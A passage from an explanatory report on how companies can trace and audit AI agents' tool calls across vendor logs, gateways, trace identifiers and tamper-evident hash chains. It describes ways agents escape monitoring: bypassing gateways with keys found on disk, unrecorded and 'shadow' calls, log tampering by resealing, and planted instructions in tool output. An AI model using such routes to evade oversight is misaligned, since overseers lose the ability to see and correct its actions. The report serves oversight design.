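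| The company's mail | The email to the repair firm | Whatever the firm did with it |

Before opening any of these logs, the investigator has to work out which hours count as Tuesday. OpenAI's and Anthropic's timestamps are in UTC. For a company in Berlin, Tuesday in winter runs from 23:00 UTC on Monday to 23:00 UTC on Tuesday. A search for Tuesday's date in UTC would miss the first hour after midnight in Berlin, when a scheduled task may have run, and include the first hour of Wednesday.

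Alice is also identified differently in each service. She has one identifier at OpenAI, another at Anthropic and an account name at Microsoft, while BigQuery records only the service account. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises customers to match on its user identifier, because that stays the same when a person's email address or name changes. This works for Anthropic's own records, but OpenAI issues different identifiers, so the company needs a list that pairs the two. Without one, the investigator has to match on email addresses. If Alice changed her surname in October, a search for her new address could miss older rows.

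The logs' different levels of detail make it hard for the investigator to count customers. The transcript has three database reads, one for customer 1182 and two for hotels with similar names, and BigQuery's log has three queries with the same customer numbers, which makes three customers. Purview has one row for Copilot's answer, which could count as one customer, because the reply mentions only Brandt Hotels, or as all 300 in the spreadsheet.

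Slack's audit log shows two searches but not whose details they returned, so the investigator needs the agent-side records. Suppose the 14 messages in the transcript contain details about Brandt Hotels and a clinic, while ChatGPT's search found only messages about Brandt Hotels. The clinic is then a fourth customer whose details were returned, although nobody opened its entry in the database.

The manager would learn that agents acting for Alice read the details of at least four customers and possibly all 300 in the spreadsheet. A summary of one customer's complaints went to the repair firm at 10:04, as Alice had asked. The logs contain no other transfer out of the company, apart from the text that the agents' makers processed on their own servers. Alice could still have pasted Copilot's reply into a private email without an agent, so the second half of the question remains partly unanswered.

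### Matching by time

Alice's case was fairly easy because the question named a person and the transcript held most of the day's work. Tracing a call is harder when the investigator starts from the service. Suppose someone finds an unexplained Slack search at 10:02:40 and wants to know whose agent made it. Slack's row has no search words, so the investigator has to look for agent-side calls made at about that time.

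The number of candidates depends mainly on whether Slack's row names the person. As an invented example, take 200 people whose agents each make 30 Slack calls an hour, all under one shared credential. The expected number of calls in a ten-second window is:

200 people × 30 calls × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 17 calls

If the row includes the person's identity, only that person's calls are candidates. At 30 calls an hour, the person's agent would make about 0.08 other calls in the same ten seconds (30 × 10 ÷ 3,600), or about one in every twelve such windows.

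| Window | Calls under the shared credential | Other calls by a named person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.7 | 0.008 |
| 10 seconds | 17 | 0.08 |
| 27 seconds | 45 | 0.23 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 0.5 |

The 27-second window is the one that an investigator would have to search for the call in Anthropic's sample transcript.

If calls came at random moments, an investigator who picked one call from the ten-second window would be right about 6% of the time under the shared credential and about 96% of the time with a name in the row. But agents don't make calls at random moments. An agent may send three searches within a second or two, and the window then holds all three even though the row names the person. The 0.08 is therefore too low for the busy moments that an investigator is likely to care about.

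Clock errors do more damage when a credential is shared, because they are harder to notice. If Slack's clock and the agent vendor's clock differ by 30 seconds, the ten-second window misses the right call. It still contains 17 other calls, so the investigator has no reason to suspect a problem. If the row included a name, the investigator could filter by it and would most likely find no calls in the window, which would prompt a wider search.

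A call's arguments can help identify it when the log doesn't record a name. BigQuery's log rows contain the text of each query, so if only one of 17 queries mentions customer 1182, the investigator can pick it out even if the time is vague. This works poorly for calls that look alike, such as an hourly search for new messages that 200 people's agents all run with the same wording.

### Who makes the case against consoles

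Vendors often write that separate consoles can't answer questions like the manager's. Splunk's *Monitoring and governing enterprise AI platforms* argues that when auditors ask what a company's AI did, the answer has to come from "somewhere other than five separate vendor consoles". Splunk sells a SIEM, and most of the other companies that make the claim sell gateways, which are servers that sit between agents and tools and record the calls.

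Zuplo, which sells a gateway, writes that direct connections "leave no trail" and that any service that does keep logs records only the shared credential. hoop.dev, another gateway seller, describes a setup on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which audit data ends up in at least three places, without uniform timestamps and often without the exact request. MintMCP offers its own gateway as a solution, with one stream of records across all MCP servers and AI clients.

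These companies profit if customers believe the claim, so it needs checking against the logs. In Alice's case, Zuplo is wrong about Anthropic and Slack. Anthropic's transcript has the arguments and results of all her sales agent's calls, and Slack's log records each search under her name. Zuplo is right about BigQuery, where the log shows only a service account, but that is because Alice's company chose a shared service account over individual sign-ins.

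Auth0, which sells sign-in software, describes the opposite problem, where a log can show that "user X did Y" when an agent acted under the user's identity. BigQuery's label for MCP queries and Slack's separate actions for AI apps already deal with this.

Splunk's point about the number of consoles is fair, since Alice alone used three AI products and most companies use several. But Splunk's typical mix includes only AI platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and models a company runs itself. A company that combined only their logs would still lack the rows from BigQuery, Slack and its mail system.

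The work is also easier than the vendors suggest. Anthropic allows 600 requests a minute, so a program could fetch a day's 2,000 transcripts in under four minutes if nothing else were using the allowance. A year's worth, at 250 working days, would take about 14 hours. An investigator can manage that for one inquiry, but a security team that wants alerts within minutes, for everybody, can't check seven places in turn.

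A central log doesn't always hold more information. Composio sells a layer through which agents reach other companies' tools, and Choubey (2026) describes its log in *AI agent observability for the tool layer*. Each row contains the user, the action, the outcome and a reference to the credential, but not the contents of the call. The manager could learn from such a row that Alice's agent read a customer's entry, but not which customer's. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* argues that gateways miss tools that run on the user's own machine, and that they can't identify the person behind a shared token. AuthZed also has a product to sell, authorization software, but its first objection follows from the gateway's location, since calls to a local tool need not pass through it.

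### Copying the logs into a SIEM

A company can copy the vendors' logs into a SIEM and search them together there, without putting anything between its agents and their tools. For example, Elastic's integration for ChatGPT Enterprise downloads OpenAI's new log files at regular intervals, and each run resumes where the last one stopped.

The integration also gives the rows common field names. In Elastic's samples, the sign-in log records a login by Alice Martin at 10:53 UTC on 15 July, and the connector log records her Slack search at 15:39. Both rows have her email address in a field called "user.email", so one search returns them in time order. The sign-in row includes a network address, which the company could look up in its own network logs, but the connector row gives only her city.

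For its Activity Feed, Anthropic lists five fields that a customer can match against other records in a SIEM:

- the user's identifier
- the user's email address
- the network address
- the program that made the request
- the time

Four of these identify a person, a device or a program. Anthropic recommends the fifth, the time, for matching events "across any source". None of the five identifies a task, so following Anthropic's instructions means matching events by person and time. Judging by the figures above, that works well if the other log names the person.

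Copying can introduce errors. If a download fails partway and the program tries again, it may receive the same event twice and count one action as two. Anthropic may also index an event after the program has collected that period, so the copy misses it, and Anthropic provides no total that would reveal the loss. It advises customers to let the collection periods overlap and to remove repeats by the event's identifier. The feed also records each use of the Compliance API, so the customer can later see who looked through its staff's activity.

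Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did* (2026) describes how to make Anthropic's OpenTelemetry stream and its Compliance API use the same names for users, tools, files and approvals before either reaches a SIEM. To reconstruct an incident, Cribl suggests looking for tool calls "shortly before or after" a policy change, which is again matching by time. Cribl also has an interest, since it sells software that does this copying. Still, customers can follow the steps in both its account and Elastic's with logs that already exist.

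The copy should make the manager's question quicker to answer, because the investigator can search for Alice in one place, with one time zone and one list of her names. But if a vendor never recorded something, the SIEM won't have it either.

### How long the records last

The other large benefit of keeping a copy is that it can outlast the vendor's log. In the favourable case, the manager asked after six days. The table shows which logs the vendors would still have if the rumour had arrived later and the company had kept no copies.

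| The rumour arrives after | OpenAI's rows | Copilot's audit rows | Anthropic's transcripts (users' machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | There | There | There |
| 5 weeks | Gone | There | There |
| 7 months | Gone | Gone, unless a policy extended them | There |

These retention periods are defaults. Microsoft automatically keeps email, file and sign-in records for a year if the user has an E5 licence, but this extension doesn't cover Copilot. In *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy?*, Ilango (2025), a Microsoft employee, also gives 180 days for Copilot interactions. An administrator can set a policy that keeps them longer, up to ten years with an extra licence. The licence has to belong to the person whose activity Microsoft records, so Alice's rows could expire before those of a colleague with a more expensive plan.

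Microsoft sets each record's expiry date when the record enters the log, and later policy changes don't alter that date. If a company extends its retention period after hearing the rumour, the longer period therefore applies only to new records.

If a company that uses Anthropic's services sets its own retention period for conversations, say 90 days, transcripts of sessions on users' machines are kept for that period instead of six years. Messages older than that become unavailable immediately, and changing the setting back doesn't restore them. An investigator who uses the export button in Anthropic's console gets audit events from the last 180 days, without chat titles or contents, while a program can fetch six years of activity events through the API.

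### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the Act's text. Deployers use an AI system in their work, as the coffee-machine company does, while providers supply it. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change the six-month minimum.

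Unlike Alice's sales assistant, an agent that ranked job applicants for the coffee-machine company would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. OpenAI's 30 days would fall about five months short of the required six. Microsoft's 180 days would fall short by only one to four days, since six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. That difference is too small to rely on, and a company could close it with a longer retention policy.

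The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26 doesn't define control. The copies in a company's own SIEM clearly qualify. OpenAI's files are a harder case, because the company can download them but can't stop OpenAI from deleting them after 30 days. If control covers only the copies a company holds, the company could escape the duty by never downloading anything, which seems odd for a rule about keeping records. A cautious company would treat any log it can export as under its control.

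The duty in Article 26 doesn't cover logs that only another company can reach, such as the repair firm's mail records. It may not cover BigQuery's rows either, even though the coffee-machine company can read them and decide how long to keep them. The duty applies to logs that the high-risk system itself generates, and BigQuery is a separate system that the agent calls. A company could therefore comply with Article 26 and still lack the logs from the services its agent called.

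For most high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* specifies what the records should help with, such as identifying risks, but not what they should contain. It prescribes contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk agents, the article does not mention tool calls, arguments or results.

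*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which a log of system events doesn't capture. This is a plausible description of failures but a less certain reading of the law, because Article 12 asks for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

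None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU's existing product rules, such as safety components.

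The rules apply to a system on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Copied data and unrecorded calls

Keeping every log for six months, or even six years, would still not fully answer the manager's question about data that moves between services. In the 10:02 task, the investigator could read the database result and the email in one transcript. Suppose Alice's agent had instead saved its summary as a document on Tuesday, and on Thursday she had asked Copilot to use it in an email to a supplier. The transcript would contain the saved text, Purview would have the document's name, and the mail system would have the message. No row in any of them would show that Thursday's email contained data an agent had read on Tuesday.

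A SIEM could link the steps if both logs recorded the same name and address for the document. They may not, since an agent on a laptop saves the document to a local folder, while Purview lists its SharePoint address. Searching for the customer's number wouldn't help either, because "Three complaints about leaks" contains neither "1182" nor "Brandt". The manager asked about Tuesday, so an investigator could easily leave out entries after midnight that day, though the data left two days later.

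Unrecorded calls are harder to handle because an investigator doesn't know how many there are. Comparing the agents' logs with a service's own log gives a rough estimate. Suppose that for one week the agents' logs and the database's log each contain 900 database reads, and that 810 reads appear in both. Each log then contains 90% of the reads in the other. If the two logs miss reads independently, the true total is about 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000. Together the logs contain 990 different reads, so about ten are in neither.

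The estimate requires reliably matching records in the two logs, which a shared credential can make impossible. It also assumes that the logs miss reads independently, but real gaps tend to occur together. For example, a developer might use Claude Code with an API key to read a test copy of the customer table in Spanner, with Google's logging at its default. That read leaves no transcript at Anthropic and no row at Google. If a whole team works this way, both logs miss the same reads, and the estimate of ten could be far too low.

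## Gateways, shared identifiers and tamper-evident logs

A company that doesn't know how many calls its logs have missed could send all its agents' calls through one server, a gateway, and record them there. Other proposals don't require rerouting the calls. One would attach the same identifier to every step of a task, so that an investigator can match rows from different logs. Another would chain a log's entries together so that any change to them can be detected.

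### One call through a gateway

Suppose Alice's company puts a gateway in front of the MCP server for its sales database. Zuplo's *Audit Every Tool Call Your Agents Make to MCP Servers* (2026) describes such an arrangement from the seller's side. The call for customer 1182 would go roughly like this:

1. The company sets up an address on the gateway that stands for the database's server, and gives the agent only that address.
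2. Alice signs in to the gateway, and her agent sends the call "get_customer" with the argument 1182.
3. The gateway checks who is calling and whether the company allows this tool. If the company doesn't, the gateway refuses the call and the database never receives it.
4. Otherwise the gateway forwards the call with a separate credential, since MCP's rules forbid it to pass on the token it received.
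5. The gateway returns the result to the agent and writes a row.

Each row in Zuplo's log contains the route, the server behind it, the caller (by email address where one exists) and an outcome, which is "denied" if the gateway refused the call. If Alice's agent tried to use a deletion tool that the company had blocked, the gateway would prevent the deletion and log the attempt, but the database's own log would have no trace of it.

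According to Zuplo, its gateway never logs customers' request bodies. The arguments of an MCP call are in the body, so the log would show that Alice's agent read an entry at 10:03 but not whose entry it was. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool's name also travels in a header, so a gateway can log it without reading the arguments. Servers reject a request whose header and body don't match, which prevents a client from labeling a deletion as a search.

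Gateway vendors differ in how much they log. Cloudflare's *New MCP Portal Logs dataset and new fields across multiple Logpush datasets* (2026) lists 19 fields for the logs of its gateway, which it calls a portal. They include the user's email address, the tool, the server and whether the call succeeded, but not the call's arguments or results. Portkey advertises that every log entry includes the exact parameters and the response.

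| Gateway | Caller | Tool | Arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuplo | Signed-in caller, by email where possible | Yes | Request bodies never logged |
| Cloudflare | Email address and user ID | Yes | Not among the fields |
| Portkey | User and team | Yes | Both |

Amazon also offers a gateway, but it redacts the contents of requests and responses in its logs, according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. AWS doesn't log the gateway's calls in CloudTrail unless the customer turns this on and pays for it.

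A gateway would remove one obstacle to answering the manager's question. BigQuery's rows show the same service account for all twelve salespeople, but the gateway's row could include Alice's name. AuthZed's objection about shared tokens applies if everyone's agents reach the gateway through one account, but not if each person signs in there.

The investigator would still have to match the gateway's row to BigQuery's. They could do this by customer number if the gateway recorded the call's arguments, but otherwise they would have only the tool's name and the time. If twelve people's agents each make 30 calls an hour, there is about one call every ten seconds, so matching by time would often work in Alice's team, but it wouldn't in a company with 200 such people.

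### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway can record only what passes through it. It misses calls to MCP servers on the user's own machine, as well as file reads and shell commands, which need no MCP server and made up most of the activity in Elastic's log. An agent with a shell can also bypass the gateway by calling a service's ordinary interface with any key it finds on the disk, as the agent at PocketOS did.

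Connectors built into a vendor's product are harder to route through a gateway. Claude's custom connectors contact the service from Anthropic's cloud. A company could probably register its gateway's address as a custom connector, but it would also have to switch off the ready-made connector for the same service. Copilot reads SharePoint files inside Microsoft's cloud, so there is no outside connection to redirect.

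Staff also connect agents to servers that nobody has registered. Cloudflare calls this "shadow" MCP traffic. Its published method for finding it searches the company's web-traffic logs for patterns typical of MCP and separates the calls that went through the portal from those that didn't. The method works only where Cloudflare already filters the company's web traffic, so a call from a vendor's cloud wouldn't appear. There may be many unregistered servers, judging by the server names in Elastic's log. A company would have to add each one it finds to the gateway or block it.

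The surest way to stop agents from bypassing the gateway is to give only the gateway working credentials. A direct call to the sales database would then fail, whether it came from a shell command or an unregistered server. But the gateway would hold the credentials for every service, and possibly a copy of everything that agents read. An attacker who took it over could do whatever any of the agents could do, and an outage would stop every agent. The takeover of OpenAI's internal package store showed that such an attack is plausible.

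### How one identifier travels

Developers can use OpenTelemetry to share an identifier between systems. It records work as spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a tool call, and has a start, an end, its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that triggered it. All the spans of one task carry the same trace identifier. If every system took part, Alice's database read could produce the four spans below, whose identifiers are invented and much shorter than real ones.

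| Span | Who writes it | Trace | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | The agent product | 7c1e | a1 | None |
| "get_customer", as sent | The agent product | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| "get_customer", as received | The MCP server | 7c1e | c3 | b2 |
| Query for customer 1182 | The database | 7c1e | d4 | c3 |

Someone who searched each system for 7c1e would find all four, without comparing clocks or guessing among twelve salespeople.

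The identifier travels in a short string called "traceparent", which contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is keeping the trace. When an agent product calls a tool, it puts this string in the "_meta" field of the MCP request. The server writes its own span with the caller's span as the parent, then sends a new traceparent to whatever it calls next. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that if the traceparent isn't passed on, the agent and the MCP server produce separate traces with nothing connecting them.

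The Model Context Protocol standardized the field names because some developers were already using "traceparent" and others might have added a prefix, which would break the link between services' records. It adopted the unprefixed name as an exception to its naming rules, and the July 2026 version of the protocol includes it.

OpenTelemetry's wider conventions for AI agents are less settled. They define the names and fields of spans for model calls and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository for them. In May 2026, according to Greptime, the conventions were still marked "Development", with no public date for a stable version. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) also described them as experimental in mid-2026, though it noted that the major tools for storing traces could already read them. Field names can therefore change, and a saved search that uses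 an old name would silently miss newer rows. The conventions also include a field for the MCP session, which the protocol has since removed. The traceparent text isn't affected, because it comes from an older web standard.

### Who sends the identifier, and who keeps it

Claude Code can trace its tool calls, but tracing is a beta feature and off by default. Once a developer turns it on, according to Anthropic, each prompt starts a new trace, and requests sent over the web to MCP servers carry the traceparent header. Each tool call also gets separate spans for the wait for permission and for the execution. The separate spans would show when a call ran, which Anthropic's transcripts give only roughly.

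Claude Code also passes the traceparent to the shell commands it runs. If Ben's agent ran report.py again, the script could attach its database queries to the same trace, which would then show what Elastic's hook log couldn't. Someone would have to add that feature to the script, and most scripts don't have it. If a company sends Claude Code's model traffic through its own proxy, Claude Code stops sending the identifier unless the company sets another option, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise.

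Support for passing the identifier is spreading through the software that developers use to build agents. The Strands Agents toolkit adds it to outgoing tool calls, and according to Strands Agents, version 2 of the standard MCP package for Python does this natively. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby package delivers the identifier to the server unchanged but leaves the server's author to connect it to a tracing system. If the author skips this step, the server receives Alice's trace identifier and discards it. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support*, for developers who build on Copilot, calls passing the identifier an advanced feature that most users don't need.

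Among the large services, Google has gone furthest. Google Cloud lists 11 products whose MCP servers accept the traceparent and write a span for each tool call, including BigQuery but not Spanner. Several conditions apply:

- The caller must set the flag that says it is keeping the trace. If a company keeps one trace in ten to save money, nine in ten tasks leave no span at Google.
- Google writes a span only if the request passes its checks on identity and permission. A refused attempt to read the salary table would leave none.
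- Each tool call gets one span and nothing below it. In the table above, Google would supply c3 but not d4, so the investigator would still have to match the call to the query in BigQuery's audit log.

Anthropic describes the traceparent on MCP requests as a header, while Google's guide describes reading it from "_meta", so the two may not match. Claude Code may send it in both places, or Google may read it from either, but a company should send a test call before relying on the link.

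AWS can pass trace identifiers to other services for agents that run on its own platform. Without an identifier, even matching calls by tool name can be unreliable, because AWS removes the prefix that agent products add. A call listed as "aws___retrieve_skill" in the agent's record appears in CloudTrail as "retrieve_skill". Neither Slack's descriptions of its audit log nor Cloudflare's field list mentions a field for an outside trace identifier, so tracing Alice's Slack search would still depend on names and times.

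### What the identifier doesn't contain

A traceparent contains only numbers, not the user's identity, although AuthZed writes that trace context carries that identity from call to call. Alice's name would be in the agent product's span, and an investigator at the database would need access to that span to learn it.

A companion field called baggage can carry extra values. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes system for managing servers, proposes using it for a user identifier and an agent identifier. The database could then write both into its own log. AAIF warns that baggage spreads further than people expect, so it should hold nothing sensitive. The sample settings for IBM's gateway turn off both baggage and its forwarding to outside services. A coded identifier that only Alice's company can translate would be a reasonable compromise.

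A trace also ends when its task ends. When Alice's agent saved a summary on Tuesday and Copilot used it on Thursday, the two tasks would have had separate traces, with only the document in common.

Bengio and colleagues, in the companion to the Singapore Consensus, leave the job of making these pieces work together to whoever runs the orchestrator, the software that passes work between agents. That is sensible because a trace starts at the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator can send the same identifier to every agent and service. But Alice used three agent products on Tuesday, each with its own orchestrator, and none of their vendors can make Slack store an identifier.

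Bengio and colleagues also report a practice that doesn't require the service to log tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its outgoing web requests, so any service that receives one can check that it came from that agent. A signature is much harder to fake than a label, but like Slack's app identifier, it identifies only the product.

### A hash chain in three records

Gateways and trace identifiers don't help if someone edits the log afterwards. The company that holds the log may have a reason to edit it, for example if its agent mishandled a customer's data. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect edits, though it can't prevent them.

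Most designs link the records by hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from the text by a fixed rule. A simplified rule might multiply the previous record's fingerprint by 7, add the number in the current record, and keep the last three digits. The first record uses 000 in place of a previous fingerprint.

| Record | Fingerprint of the record before | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|
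| 1. Slack search, 14 messages | 000 | 014 |
| 2. Read customer 1182 | 014 | 280 |
| 3. Email sent, 3 complaints | 280 | 963 |

The calculation for record 2 is 14 × 7 + 1182 = 1280, which gives the fingerprint 280. If someone changes 1182 to 1183 to hide the read, the fingerprint becomes 281, but record 3 still contains 280. Anyone who repeats the calculations will find the mismatch without needing a password or the company's permission.

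The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing 1182 to 2182 also gives 280. Real systems use rules such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints 64 characters long. Nobody has published a practical way to make two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A chain alone doesn't protect against tampering by whoever holds the whole file, even with better fingerprints. The holder can change record 2 and recalculate everything after it. Record 3 would then contain 281, its own fingerprint would become 970, and the sums would all be right again. The holder could also delete record 2 and reseal the file, leaving two records and a final fingerprint of 101. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because no later record refers to it. If the agent's read never reached the log, the chain is valid without any recalculation.

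### What an outside witness adds

Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, chains an agent's tool calls, model calls, data accesses and approvals in this way. It can also take in rows from gateways and OpenTelemetry, so a company could chain records it already collects. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) illustrates the resealing problem with a vendor that deletes the records of an embarrassing day. Zorz also describes Kuan's answer, a witness outside the vendor's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint.

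In the example, a witness that visited after the email would hold "3 records, 963". The edited and resealed file would show "3 records, 970", and the file with the database read removed would show "2 records, 101". Either mismatch would reveal the forgery.

The witness protects records only once it has checked the log, so if it checks hourly, the vendor can rewrite the last hour. It also can't detect a record that was never written, because the count it stores would not include it. A witness run by the vendor gives the vendor's customers no proof, and Kuan intends to fund the project by selling a hosted witness. Kuan says vendors will adopt the log because it helps them close deals, but that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

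### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a more elaborate version and measured it. Each event has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic policy check
- a person's approval, with the prompt that person was shown
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources and earlier outputs that the agent had used
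- the versions of the software involved
- for work passed between agents, who asked whom

Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran is a good idea, since the two can differ. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because the model's developer may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder chains the events and then seals them in batches. It hashes the events of a batch in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains. The company can then prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by showing about seven fingerprints instead of the other 99 events. The recorder publishes each batch's final fingerprint, linked to the previous batch's, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and no single company controls. This gives outsiders an independent record to check the log against.

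For the main test, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial agent activity and recorded it in five ways, from unprotected plain text to the full system. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and ran the checker.

| Tampering | Plain log | With a hash chain | With sealed batches | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
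| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% reflects a weakness at the end of the chain, where the checker missed one position out of ten, the last event. "Keep two versions" means showing different histories to different parties, such as a customer and an insurer. Each version is consistent by itself, so only a fingerprint published outside the company can expose the second. The checker raised no false alarms. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they are better evidence that the code works than that the method would survive a determined attacker.

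The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for the plain log. This is negligible next to the time a tool call over the internet takes. Each event took up 512 bytes, versus 272 in the plain log. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because sealing a batch includes preparing a blockchain transaction. A live system could do this in the background.

Publishing the fingerprints would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. These are estimates, because Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and assumed the fees. The 13 million events that Elastic collected in two months would cost about $300 to cover on the secondary network and nearly $900,000 on the main one. At one event a second, cutting the batch size from 100 events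 to ten would shorten the period that a forger could rewrite from 100 seconds to 10, but raise the cost on the secondary network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for disputes in which the parties never agreed whom to trust. Such a dispute could arise between Alice's company and the repair firm if their agents started giving each other work. A company that audits only itself can combine a hash chain with storage that can't be overwritten, and two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. Nobody has yet compared these options in practice, as the tests included no rival system.

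The fields also made searching easier. A text search of the plain log for the policy check on one dangerous action returned 79 rows, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned just that row. The comparison overstates the recorder's advantage, because the people who built it also wrote the questions, and a mature audit product would do better than a text search.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim to catch actions that bypass the recorder. They suggest combining it with a gateway that runs on special hardware, which could prove to an outsider that the gateway was running the published version of its software. That would make the recording harder to switch off, but calls that never reach a gateway would still go unrecorded.

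### The log as a target

All of these remedies work better when they record more, but a fuller log is also more useful to a thief. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's view that agents' logs are attack surfaces and need their own protection. In AuthZed's example, an agent summarises a support ticket that contains a credit-card number, a gateway copies the text into a central log, and the company later has to remove the number from records designed never to change. AuthZed also warns that a tool's output can contain planted instructions, which could do damage when a member of the security team opens them in a vulnerable console.

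Halo-record keeps no raw arguments. It stores a hash of each value and a summary, and removes from the summary anything that matches the usual formats of passwords and personal data. This pattern matching should catch a card number, but probably not a sentence like "the night manager at Brandt Hotels is off sick".

Hashing protects short values less than it seems to. If a row contains the plain hash of a customer number and the company has 5,000 customers, an investigator or a thief can hash all 5,000 numbers in well under a second and find the match. Hashing every possible ten-digit phone number would take about 17 minutes on a computer that tries ten million a second. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops a thief who doesn't have the key, but the investigator then needs it too.

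If longer text is hashed, the log loses most of what the manager asked for. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, so the investigator couldn't tell that the summary in the email came from customer 1182's entry. The log would hold only 14 fingerprints for the 14 Slack messages, or one for all of them together. The investigator would never find the clinic whose details were in those messages, because nobody would think to guess the exact wording of a message about a clinic.

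AAIF advises teams to store metadata first and to capture full content only for a sample of tasks, for failures, or while debugging. This works well for finding faults but poorly for finding leaks, because the software would record an email as a success even if it sent the wrong customer's details to the repair firm.

Restricting access to sensitive text preserves more evidence than leaving it out of the record. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's conventions omit prompts and replies by default, and for sensitive data they recommend storing the text separately, with only a reference to it in the span. The separate store can have its own expiry date and a short list of permitted readers. After the text expires, the reference can no longer be used to retrieve it.

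The Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each event under its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. This limit depends on the company's cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. Encryption also helps with the card number, since the company can make it unreadable by destroying the key, without breaking the chain. Destroying only that event's key isn't enough, because the company could regenerate it from the batch's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys counts as deletion under European privacy law.

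AuthZed would log the permission check that precedes each call rather than the call's content. The log would record who asked, for which resource, and whether access was allowed. If the sales database checked permissions customer by customer, the log would show that Alice's agent was allowed to read entry 1182 at 10:03, without recording any customer data. It wouldn't show whether the agent read the entry or what the email contained.
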